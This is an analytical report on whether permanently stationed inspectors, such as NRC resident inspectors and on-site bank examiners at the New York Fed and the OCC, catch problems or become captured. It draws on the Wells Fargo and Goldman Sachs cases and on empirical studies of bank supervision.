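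Nuclear inspectors also work from samples, but a resident can stand in the room while a backup generator starts. A bank examiner more often checks that the bank has competent people testing its controls and that somebody acts on what they report. Examiners do some testing of their own. The OCC requires them to look at internal auditors' working papers in every cycle, although they don't normally review the external auditors' papers. They rarely ask customers whether the bank's records are correct, and they need a deputy comptroller's permission to do so. This approach allows a few dozen people to cover a very large bank, but they depend heavily on honest records and managers.

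Outsiders also see much less of the results of bank examinations than of nuclear inspections. The NRC publishes its inspection reports, down to green findings such as those at Palisades. Bank supervisors keep ratings, examination reports and most of their demands confidential, though the OCC publishes its evaluations of how well banks serve their local communities. The public usually learns of a problem only when an agency issues a formal order or when an investigation after a failure or scandal makes the records public.

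### From a comment to an order

A supervisor who finds a weakness can mention it informally, demand a correction or impose a legally binding order. Eisenbach and colleagues counted the actions that the New York Fed took against the largest firms it oversaw between January 2011 and November 2014. The counts are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Response | What it involves | Usually public? | Number |
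|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | An informal comment | No | Not counted |
| Matter requiring attention | A demand to correct a weakness within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The same, for urgent, serious or repeated problems | No | 160 |
| Memorandum of understanding or "4(m)" agreement | A broader agreement, often covering several problems and restricting the firm until it fixes them | No | 20 |
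| Formal action, such as a cease and desist order | Binding terms, with fines or other penalties for failing to meet them | Yes | 20 |

Only about one action in 77 was therefore of a kind the public would normally hear about. Supervisors can start at any of these steps if a problem is bad enough. The OCC has no separate category for urgent matters, but otherwise responds in much the same way.

In a matter requiring attention, examiners identify the weakness and set a deadline. The bank replies with a plan, which should address the underlying cause and name the people responsible. Examiners track the plan's progress, then check that the correction works and seems likely to last before they close the matter. A bank that does too little can face a stronger action. By November 2014, the New York Fed had closed 680 matters after an average of 1.4 years each. Another 660 were still open, after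 an average of 1.7 years.

Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, on-site bank examiners do not decide alone on the most serious responses. OCC enforcement actions against large banks go to a committee of senior officials, which Curry set up to work independently of the examiners' chain of command.

### Wells Fargo on the ladder

The public can follow one problem at Wells Fargo from an examiner's question to a formal order. The bank pressed its staff to sell each household an average of eight products. To meet their targets, some employees opened deposit and credit card accounts that customers had not asked for and moved customers' money into them. The most detailed account of the OCC's response is *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), an audit by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General.

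In December 2009 an OCC examiner read an ethics hotline report from the bank that listed 521 complaints about sales that year. The examiner asked senior managers about them in January 2010. The head of the retail bank replied that there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. In March the OCC issued a demand, known as a matter requiring attention, about how the bank handled complaints in general, not the sales practices behind them. The bank built a central complaint system that left out the hotline cases.

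The original deadline was April 2011. The OCC extended it three times and closed the matter in October 2013, moving the unfinished work into another demand. Meanwhile, its examiners kept noting that employees were manipulating sales to earn bonuses. They planned to examine incentive pay in 2011 but switched the focus to the bank's internal audits of pay. They also reviewed a sample of 14 hotline cases and found nothing wrong with how the bank had handled them.

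The *Los Angeles Times* reported the sales pressure in late 2013. In January 2014, managers told the OCC that the bank had dismissed 30 people. That number seemed trivial to examiners because the bank had about 200,000 employees, and they scheduled a review for the following fiscal year. They did not learn until May 2015 that 230 people had left because of the bank's investigation. The OCC later alleged that even this number was misleading, because the retail bank was dismissing between 1,000 and 2,000 employees a year for sales-related misconduct.

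Once examiners looked at sales practices directly, they moved up the ladder fairly quickly:

- In April 2015 the OCC issued a matter requiring attention on the retail bank's oversight of sales.
- In June it issued five more, on the example set by senior managers, the oversight of sales across the bank, complaints, the testing of branch sales practices, and the failure of internal audit to spot the problem. It also told the bank to compensate customers.
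- In July it formally notified the bank that it had fallen short of the OCC's standards for large banks.
- In July 2016 it told the bank's chairman that the sales practices were "unsafe or unsound", the legal ground for an order.
- On 8 September 2016 it issued a public cease and desist order and a $35 million penalty.

The CFPB fined the bank another $100 million. The OCC ended its order in 2024, according to InvestmentNews.

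The OCC issued the order 17 months after its first demand about sales, but that demand came more than five years after the examiner's question. The examiners gave the auditors several reasons for the delay. They had never seen deposit accounts as a serious risk, because such accounts do not cause banks to fail. The team was short of compliance staff and busy with two earlier enforcement orders. It planned its work 6 to 18 months ahead and found the plan hard to change. Wells Fargo also had a good reputation, and its managers' explanations sounded reasonable and unrehearsed.

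Some of this is persuasive, and the auditors had the benefit of hindsight. But the hotline numbers were in the examiners' own files, and OCC guidance already called for some testing even in areas that seemed low-risk. The OCC's internal review, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), concluded that the team had paid too much attention to the bank's processes and too little to the information they produced. In *Testimony of Thomas J. Curry* (2016), Curry told the Senate that the OCC needed to identify problems and act on them faster.

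Managers also misled the examiners. Wells Fargo admitted to prosecutors in 2020 that some leaders of the retail bank had played down the sales pressure and the scale of the problem during the examinations in February and May 2015.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the bank regulators have been telling examiners to concentrate on risks that could do a bank serious financial damage. On 29 October 2025 the Federal Reserve's supervision division sent staff a memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), on how to carry out the priorities of Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. The Fed published it three weeks later. Smith and Cowley (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that the directives significantly reduced how closely examiners scrutinized banks. Bowman disagreed with that description, saying in the Fed's announcement (Federal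 Reserve, 2025) that the approach "is not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it".

Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reports that the day after the memo went out, Bowman told the division it would shrink from nearly 500 authorized positions to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through voluntary departures and retirements. The cut applies only to the Fed's headquarters staff, but it may still affect examiners at the regional Reserve Banks, because headquarters staff help set the examiners' priorities and draft the more serious actions against banks.

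In April 2026 the Fed replaced the memo with a longer one, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concluded that the new principles favoured banks on balance, especially on criticisms and enforcement. It also noted that the Fed could apply them at once, without the public procedure that a new regulation requires.

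The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) went through that procedure and adopted a binding rule on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November. The agencies have had the power to issue orders against "unsafe or unsound" practices for decades, but no regulation had defined the phrase. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention and unsafe* (2026), a practice must now depart from generally accepted standards of prudence to qualify. It must also have materially damaged the bank's finances, or be likely, if continued, to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

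The rule also sets a stricter standard for issuing matters requiring attention and requires examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documentation, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026). Examiners can still raise some concerns that do not meet this standard, because the agencies adopted separate standards for supervisory observations and for telling banks about violations of law. The Fed did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

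Banks had been asking for something like this for years. *Regulators Raise the Bar* (Winthrop & Weinstine, 2026) describes their complaints that examiners reached inconsistent findings, issued more and more matters requiring attention, and criticized practices that neither broke a law nor threatened the bank's finances. The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that examiners have had too much discretion and that their supposedly informal demands often work as orders. The New York Fed's figures give some support to the complaint about volume. The largest firms it supervises received an average of more than 100 matters requiring attention each in under four years, and it is unlikely that all of them deserved a board's attention.

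The secrecy of bank examinations makes the complaint about discretion more serious. A licensee can contest an NRC finding in a public letter, and outsiders can compare how the NRC's regions grade similar problems, but only the agencies can make that comparison for banks. The OCC became slightly more open in August 2026, when it published its internal manual on matters requiring attention for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement* (2026).

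Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused the Fed of "recycling its pre-2008 financial crisis playbook" by cutting supervisors while loosening rules for big banks, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve to Cut Staff and Management Layers at Supervision Division*. A practical objection is that if examiners have to connect each sign of weak management to material financial harm, they may have to wait until the harm is close. These signs often appear in a bank's policies, processes and records before they appear in its finances, and a permanent team is useful partly because it can notice them early.

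Wells Fargo is a hard case for the new rule. Most of the OCC's demands in 2015 concerned governance, complaints and audit. In 2010, examiners would probably have struggled to show that unwanted accounts threatened the finances of such a large and profitable bank. The damage did eventually become financial, as the Fed capped the bank's growth from 2018 to 2025. A supporter of the rule could reply that the examiners had too many priorities in 2010 and that a shorter list would have given them time to investigate. But they gave sales practices low priority because they thought deposits posed little financial risk, and the new rule gives examiners more reason to make that choice.

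The OCC has also stopped treating damage to a bank's reputation as a separate category of risk, and removed it from the examiners' handbook in March 2025. OCC reviewers had earlier criticized the agency's Wells Fargo team for leaving customer complaints out of its assessment of that risk. Matters requiring attention remain confidential, so outsiders may be able to tell from published totals that examiners are issuing fewer of them, but not which concerns examiners have stopped raising.

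## Do inspectors who stay come to share the firm's views?

People worried about this before most resident inspectors had started work, and there is still little evidence on it. Most of it concerns banks, and the most detailed evidence comes from one institution, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

### How it could happen

An inspector who hopes to work for the firm has a reason not to annoy it, particularly if the firm pays better than the government. David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, told a Senate subcommittee that all bright mid-career regulators "harbor some hope" of an offer from a firm they regulate (Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*). If he is right and the hope makes them lenient, inspectors should be most lenient shortly before they leave, and fewer should move to banks when their agency is strict. It should not matter much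 whether they are based at the bank, since a visiting examiner can want a job there too.

Beim also thinks that examiners defer to banks because they need bankers to explain things. The documents a bank hands over may not reveal what it is trying to do. In 1979, as a banker, he began building a business in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. About a year later, officials from the New York Fed came to ask him how swaps worked, and after several hours they still had only an elementary grasp of the subject. In his view, a regulator who confronts a bank will get only the facts. If he is right, examiners will be gentle wherever the business is new or complicated, whatever their career plans. Deference should be less of a problem at a nuclear plant, where a resident inspector can check a good deal by looking.

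In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak tries to explain why regulators might favour an industry without wanting anything from it. He argues that they are more willing to accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status or who move in the same social circles. He draws on experiments in which these things influenced people who had no rational reason to care about them. In one, players offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores. In a study of supermarket cashiers, a cashier's speed depended on the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but only if they often shared shifts. Kwak infers that she cared what they thought because she would keep meeting them.

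An on-site examiner meets the bank's managers repeatedly. If the resulting social ties are the problem, leniency should grow with time and contact, and a transfer should interrupt it. Deference to highly paid experts needs no time to develop, so it could also affect an examiner who is only visiting. It should be strongest where the subject is technical and the pay gap is wide.

Kwak mainly asks why agencies accepted the industry's case for deregulation, so most of his examples concern people who write rules, but two are closer to on-site inspection. In 2010, staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial firm, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator. Kwak thinks examiners stationed at a bank come to identify with it, although the person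 may only have meant that they worked in the same building. His other example is the government's offshore oil inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Almost all had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected, according to one employee of their agency, and some had lifelong friends there. They had these ties before they became inspectors, so moving them more often within the area would not have removed the ties.

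Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because a regulator who agrees with the industry can always give respectable reasons. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he said the hard part of writing the paper was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

### Why job-seekers might be tougher

The hope of a job at a bank could also make examiners stricter. Banks may want to hire former examiners who know the rules thoroughly and can spot trouble, and examiners can show these skills by being demanding. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, call a version of this idea "regulatory schooling". In their version, working under complicated rules teaches regulators something that banks will later pay for, so more regulators should move to banks when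 enforcement is strict. But this also gives regulators a reason to favour rules that are more complicated than the public needs.

### Beim's review of the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked Beim to work out what it should learn from the financial crisis. Beim spent the summer on this with eight of its senior officials. According to ProPublica, he interviewed dozens of employees and could ask anyone anything. The report was supposed to stay confidential, which probably made people franker. A commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011 among hundreds of other documents.

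Beim found that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. He also found that officers deferred intensely to their own superiors and that staff were afraid to speak up. The search for consensus weakened their findings as they went through layers of review. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark from the report, and he refused.

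People who worry about long postings usually have in mind friendships that grow slowly, and three weeks is too short for that. If the supervisor was right, new examiners were picking up an existing attitude from the bank or from their own colleagues.

The review also contains the closest thing to a comparison of examiners who stayed and examiners who moved. At the time, the New York Fed had both "relationship managers" at individual banks and travelling risk specialists. Members of the risk teams complained that the relationship teams acted as gatekeepers, and some examiners thought the relationship managers were too deferential to the banks' executives. These complaints fit the idea that permanent posting makes examiners softer, but they could also reflect the two groups' competition for control of the same examinations, or the fact that the relationship managers' job depended more on getting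 along with the bank.

Beim told the Senate that he had found no evidence of the New York Fed putting banks' interests ahead of the public's. But he had found a great deal of what he called the "weak form" of capture, in which a regulator fails to enforce its rules strictly. Much of what he described may be better called timidity than capture. His explanation, that examiners hope for jobs and need the banks' help, is informed opinion that the review did not test.

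### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive. On 31 October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She soon became worried about what she was seeing and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The New York Fed fired her on 23 May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from the recordings in September 2014.

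Much of the recorded discussion concerns a deal between Goldman and Banco Santander, a Spanish bank under pressure to show it had enough capital. Goldman told the examiners about the deal on a Friday in January 2012, and it closed that Sunday. Santander transferred some shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them. This reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put Goldman's fee at $40 million.

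Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and said he wanted to keep Goldman's executives nervous. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed, and Silva knew he had never given one. When the team raised this, a Goldman executive said the clause was there for the firm's benefit and did not oblige it to get approval, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, although the law already required it to provide whatever the New York Fed asked for. The team considered a letter that would express concern without requiring Goldman to do anything, but it is unclear whether anyone sent it. Segarra suggested finding out whether Goldman had done the necessary money-laundering checks, since a failure to do so might have justified a stronger response, but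 her colleagues ignored the suggestion.

Segarra examined whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. One Goldman executive told examiners there was no single policy. Another, who was responsible for managing conflicts, said the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. In spring 2012 the specialists who did Segarra's job at other banks agreed that Goldman fell short, according to Segarra and another examiner who was present.

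In May a member of Silva's team pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva and his deputy then spent about 40 minutes trying to persuade Segarra to drop her conclusion that Goldman had no policy. Silva suggested she say instead that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and needed to improve it dramatically. Segarra would not change her conclusion, but said that if her superiors overruled her after she submitted it, she would accept their decision. About a week later Silva fired her, telling her she put her own judgment above everyone else's.

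The New York Fed (2014) responded that it dismissed Segarra purely for her performance. It said she had never worked as an examiner before, that senior members of the team had taken her concerns seriously, and that she had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. It also said its several stages of review helped ensure that findings were sound. Beim had criticized these stages for watering findings down, and they may well do both. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts, but two compliance experts who read Goldman's code of conduct for ProPublica thought the code did not meet the Fed's guidance.

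The public has heard only a small part of the 46 hours of recordings, chosen by journalists. The journalists approached four colleagues from Silva's side of the team, and none would comment. The recordings give some support to the complaints about Segarra's manner, since she sometimes interrupted people, including her bosses.

Segarra sued the New York Fed and three supervisors in October 2013 under a law that protects whistleblowers at banking agencies. Insurance Journal's *Judge Denies New York Fed Employee Whistleblower Protection Over Firing* (2014) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, calling her failure to connect her disclosures about Goldman to her firing "fatal". She lost her appeal in September 2015. In *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), the appeals court held that the law did not apply to the supervisors because they were not working on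 behalf of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A companion order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), rejected her claim against the New York Fed. The case ended without a trial on why the New York Fed fired her.

### Capture, agreement or timid superiors

Silva does not sound like an admirer of Goldman in the recordings, so they are not clear proof of capture. He told his team he had been disappointed in 2008, when Goldman's executives at first balked at helping to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers and, in his view, "weren't thinking as Americans". He also said he disliked the Santander deal. He told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because the lawyer did not want the Fed to claim powers it lacked, which may have been correct legal advice. An examiner who drops a complaint because the bank has broken no rule is not captured, even if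 the decision pleases the bank.

Silva and Segarra may also have disagreed honestly about the conflicts policy. Both thought Goldman's arrangements were inadequate, but they disagreed about whether to call them a policy. A useful test would be whether the New York Fed would have read the same documents the same way at another bank. The best evidence on this comes from Segarra's fellow specialists, who covered other banks and apparently agreed with her. But there is no record of how the New York Fed settled a similar case elsewhere.

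The pressure on Segarra came from her own colleagues. Johnathon Kim, who supervised her from the specialists' side, praised her work but told her to be more "relational" and not to say "definitely" unless others agreed. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* describes similar trouble on the JPMorgan team, where, by Kim's account, the senior official held up specialists' investigations until she had all the information herself. An examiner who had never been inside either bank could have met the same resistance. Segarra herself did not soften during her almost seven months assigned to Goldman.

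The case is good evidence that the New York Fed was cautious, but weak evidence that stationing examiners at a bank causes such caution. The clearest sign of capture by any route is the remark about not discouraging Goldman from disclosing deals, which fits Beim's point that examiners depend on the bank's cooperation. The recordings fit less well with the theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope for jobs in the industry. Beim noted that Silva left for GE Capital in 2013, and asked how that possibility could not have been in the back of Silva's mind. But Segarra, the examiner who pressed Goldman hardest, had repeatedly interviewed for jobs there, three times according to Goldman and four by her own recollection.

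Dudley told the Senate subcommittee in November 2014 that he knew the risk of becoming too cosy with large financial firms, and he promised to improve supervision (Gandel, 2014, *Fed says it needs to review its bank review process, yet again*).

### What career records show

Researchers have tried to look past single cases by following many people's careers. Lucca and colleagues, one of whom worked at the New York Fed, used a professional networking site to collect 34,064 profiles of people who had worked for a federal or state bank regulator. The profiles covered about 25 years. They also counted the most severe formal actions against banks, such as cease and desist orders, for each agency, state and year, and then examined whether regulators were more or less likely to leave for private jobs when enforcement was strict.

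More regulators left for the private sector in strict periods, whereas fewer should have left if they won those jobs by being lenient. The pattern held when the researchers compared states within the same year, so the national economy does not explain it. Even more people joined the regulators than left in strict periods. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the results fit regulatory schooling better than an exchange of favours. They cite another study with a similar result, in which more state regulators left for the private sector when they had given banks harsher ratings.

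Another possible explanation is that a bank in trouble with its regulator needs people who understand regulation and hires whoever is available. The figures show how many people left in strict periods, but not whether those people had been strict themselves. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent" and accept that it cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

They also found that regulators were having more trouble keeping staff. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest. The prospect of a bank job therefore probably became relevant to more examiners, whatever its effect on their judgment.

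*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines what happens at a firm after it hires a former regulator. It covers executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015, including former employees of the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to a later study, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, about 31 percent of the 994 firms had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a regulator.

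In the quarter after a hire, measures of the firm's risk fell significantly and signs of risk management increased. The effect was strongest when the new executive came from an agency that directly monitors financial risk, and it did not appear at unregulated firms. This suggests that firms were hiring people who knew how to control risk, although some firms may have hired them because they had already decided to take less risk. Shive and Forster report that share prices also rose by an industry-adjusted average of 0.6 percent on the day a firm announced a hire. Investors may have valued the new executive's skills or expected easier treatment from the regulator.

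Neither study can show whether being stationed at a bank changes an examiner's judgment. Shive and Forster measure what happens after someone has left government, and their subjects are top executives, while most on-site examiners are far more junior. Lucca and colleagues do not separate people who write rules from people who examine banks, and they measure strictness by counting formal orders, which leaves out nearly everything an on-site examiner does. An examiner who went easy on a bank would usually do it by not issuing a matter requiring attention, or by closing one early. Both studies also concern job changes, so they provide little evidence about Kwak's routes, which can affect an examiner who never plans to leave.

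### The nuclear evidence

A resident inspector seems more exposed to social ties than an examiner at a large bank, because a resident has far fewer colleagues on site. But there is much less evidence about residents. The NRC's trial in the 1970s left open whether they come to share the firm's views, and the agency's later reviews did little to settle the question.

In 1997 the NRC Commissioners asked their staff how to balance objectivity against experience. Callan answered that objectivity meant basing conclusions on observable facts rather than emotion or prejudice, and that the five-year rotation limit then in force appeared to have helped maintain it. The section of his paper headed "Objectivity - Maintenance and Measurement" describes what the NRC expected of inspectors and how managers were supposed to oversee them, but it includes no measurements of objectivity.

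From 1984 to 1988 the NRC set no fixed limit on how long a resident could stay, so it could have compared what long-serving residents and newcomers reported. Callan mentions no such comparison. Long stays were uncommon by the time he wrote. In November 1997 residents had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current plant, and senior residents 2.1 years. The average resident had had little time to get to know the plant or grow too close to the people running it.

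There is also little evidence on how often resident inspectors go to work for the companies they regulated. Seventeen residents left the NRC in fiscal 1997, more than twice as many as the year before, and only one of them retired. Callan does not say how many of the others went to work for licensees. There appears to be no study of nuclear inspectors like the one by Lucca and colleagues.

The NRC's inspector general surveyed residents for an audit published in March 2014. The results that Lochbaum reports are about support, training and staffing rather than objectivity, but one may still be relevant. Only 52 percent of residents felt that they got timely, high-quality technical help from the agency with regulatory questions. A resident who can't get an answer from NRC colleagues may rely more on the licensee's engineers, who know the plant best and have an interest in the answer. The resident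 would then depend on the firm for information, which is the problem Beim saw at banks, but the survey results don't show whether this happens.

Neither Callan's paper nor Lochbaum's article describes a resident who went easy on a licensee. This is weak reassurance, because Callan and Lochbaum weren't looking for one, and such a case would be hard to spot in the NRC's public reports. A researcher could compare the number of findings at a plant before and after a change of resident, but a drop might mean that the new resident was lenient, that the plant had improved, or that the regional office had changed its view of what counts as minor.

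## Does a permanent presence find problems and get them fixed?

An inspector who persuades a licensee to replace a failing pump may have prevented an accident, but nobody can count accidents that did not happen. Comparing heavily supervised firms with lightly supervised ones doesn't help much either. Regulators send more people to the firms that worry them, so a simple comparison would suggest that examiners cause bad loans. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) reports that the Federal Reserve spends two to three times as many hours supervising poorly rated banking companies as highly rated ones.

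Economists estimate the effect of supervision by studying cases where the amount of it changed, or differed between firms, for reasons unrelated to the firms' condition. All the studies below concern banks. Every operating nuclear site in the United States has had a resident inspector since 1981, so there are no plants without one for comparison.

### When the supervisors quit

In September 1983 the regional body that supervised savings banks in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s and got it once the politicians who had protected Little Rock lost influence. Because the office moved hastily and offered small relocation packages, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions.

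Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the federally chartered savings banks in this district with those in the rest of the country, which had to follow the same rules but had kept their supervisors. By the end of 1985, the comparison suggests, losing their supervisors had led the district's banks to hold about 7 percentage points more of their assets in risky property investments than they otherwise would have. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly, but only because they relied heavily on accounting items that inflated it. Without those items, it fell by about 1 percent of assets.

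The same pattern appears when Kandrac and Schlusche compare Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri. Neither state produced much oil, so oil, which was important to the economies of Texas and Louisiana, probably doesn't explain the pattern. Commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate, in a calculation they call naive, that the loss of supervisors led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

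Early in 1986, the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners to inspect the region's banks for six weeks. The inspections led to many enforcement actions and more than 500 criminal referrals, and the build-up of risky investments stopped. The visiting staff had known nothing about the banks beforehand. Their success is good evidence that supervision works, but it somewhat weakens the case that supervisors need long familiarity with a firm to restrain it.

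This is the cleanest of the studies but also the most extreme, because supervision nearly disappeared for two years, just after Congress had allowed savings banks into businesses they did not understand. Moving bank examiners to an office across town is a much milder change.

### When the office moved further away

The OCC has more than 60 field offices, whose examiners travel to nearby banks. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) traced these offices through 30 years of the agency's internal telephone directories and studied what banks did after their nearest office closed. The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business and had staff to spare, so the closures had little to do with the condition of the banks the small office examined.

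*Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarizes the three researchers' early results. After a closure, the affected banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7 percent (for example, from 10 percent to about 9.6 percent) relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area. The ratio fell because the banks paid out more to shareholders, not because they lost money. They raised their dividends by 10 percent more than unaffected banks did. Failures rose two to three years later, although the increase was tiny in absolute terms, at most about 0.05 percentage points a quarter.

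Several other results in Gopalan and colleagues' 2017 presentation support their reading. Banks became more cautious when an office opened nearby, and state-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, did not react to closures. Banks that had dealt with the closed office for longest changed less than the others, which counts against the idea that the closures did harm by breaking up old relationships.

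Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found much the same across three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. Banks whose regulator's office closed increased their lending by 6 to 10 percent, especially riskier lending such as commercial property loans. Those whose office closed before the financial crisis were more likely to fail during it. In both studies, banks became riskier when their examiners moved away, whereas they should have become safer if closeness mainly led to capture.

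Both studies tested the effect of how far visiting examiners have to drive, and neither looked at examiners who worked inside a bank. Lim and colleagues deliberately chose small community banks because their examiners travel. A long drive might make visits shorter or rarer, or mean that examiners hear less gossip about which local developers are in trouble. Those effects don't directly show whether examiners should work inside the bank.

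### More hours, and one very thorough visit

Hirtle and colleagues studied the attention supervisors give to banks. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts under a 1913 law, and the boundaries have barely changed while banks have grown and moved. A bank with $20 billion in assets may therefore be among the largest in one district but not in another. Supervisors spend roughly twice as many hours on the largest few banks in each district as on similar banks elsewhere, apparently because senior officials concentrate on the largest banks in their own district.

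Hirtle and colleagues matched these top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked banks' share of troubled loans was about 25 percent lower, and their earnings were much steadier. The difference was largest in downturns. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly, which suggests that the extra scrutiny did them little harm.

The result for bad loans is only weakly significant, and being a region's leading bank may bring advantages that the matching doesn't account for. A bigger limitation is that the study excludes the very largest banks, because every district treats banks of that size as a priority and there are no lower-priority banks of similar size to match them with. The biggest top-ranked bank in the comparison had just under $100 billion in assets, less than a twentieth of JPMorgan's.

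During Portugal's debt crisis, supervisors sent inspectors into the country's eight largest banking groups, which held about 80 percent of the banking system's assets. The inspectors visited the banks but were not permanently stationed there. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, examines whether the inspections changed how the banks treated "zombie" firms, borrowers that are effectively insolvent but stay alive on new loans. Banks keep lending to such firms to avoid admitting that the old loans are bad.

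The inspections were far more intrusive than usual. Bonfim and colleagues report that 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors went through individual credit files, questioned loan officers and could ask borrowers for information. The researchers compared loans to the same firm from inspected and uninspected banks, before and after the visit. They found that an inspected bank became 20 percent less likely to refinance a zombie firm, and that the change lasted after the inspectors left. Nobody had told the banks which borrowers to drop, but once they had to recognize the losses, they had little reason to keep hiding them.

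The 2012 inspection covered only construction, property and related businesses, and the banks changed their lending only there. They kept refinancing insolvent firms in other sectors until a second, general inspection the following year. A standing team might do better because the bank cannot be sure where the team will look next, but only if the team sometimes looks closely and with little warning. At Wells Fargo, examiners were present for years without testing the sales practices that mattered.

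### Nobody has tested the desk itself

In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing on-site and off-site work. They studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies. They first built a model to predict each confidential rating from past ratings, accounts and market prices, which explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation. They then looked at when examiners departed from the prediction, reasoning that examiners would do so more often if they had learned something that was not in the public data.

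The gap between actual and predicted ratings was 0.027 of a grade larger for on-site examinations than for off-site ones, about 12 percent of the average gap. Nearly all of this extra gap came from privately held companies. Being on site made little difference at publicly traded companies, which already disclose a great deal and have analysts studying their figures. Most of the largest American banks are publicly traded.

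A rating that differs from the predicted one is not necessarily more accurate, and examiners differ in how strict they are. Still, the differences mattered, since banks rated one grade worse than predicted later shrank their assets by 5.9 percent. The comparison also covers single examinations, not the year-round work of a standing team.

The pandemic could have provided a better test. Until then, examiners had a permanent presence inside the largest banks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank Exams Will Regain Human Touch When Pandemic Recedes*, and then they had to work from home. But they all left at about the same time, in the middle of an economic shock, which makes it hard to find a comparison. Shin's *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* used the same episode, but it again tested distance, comparing banks near a field office with banks far from one. It found that the distant banks took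 more risk.

There is fairly strong evidence that supervisory attention makes banks safer, and reasonable evidence that having examiners nearby helps. No study here isolates the effect of permanent residence. That effect seems likely to be positive where residence brings more attention, and small where a regulator would watch the firm just as closely from its own office.

### Four steps from a sign to a repair

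Inspection prevents harm only if someone sees a sign of trouble, understands what it means and reports it to people with the power to respond, and those people act. Being on site helps most with seeing the sign and may do little for the other steps.

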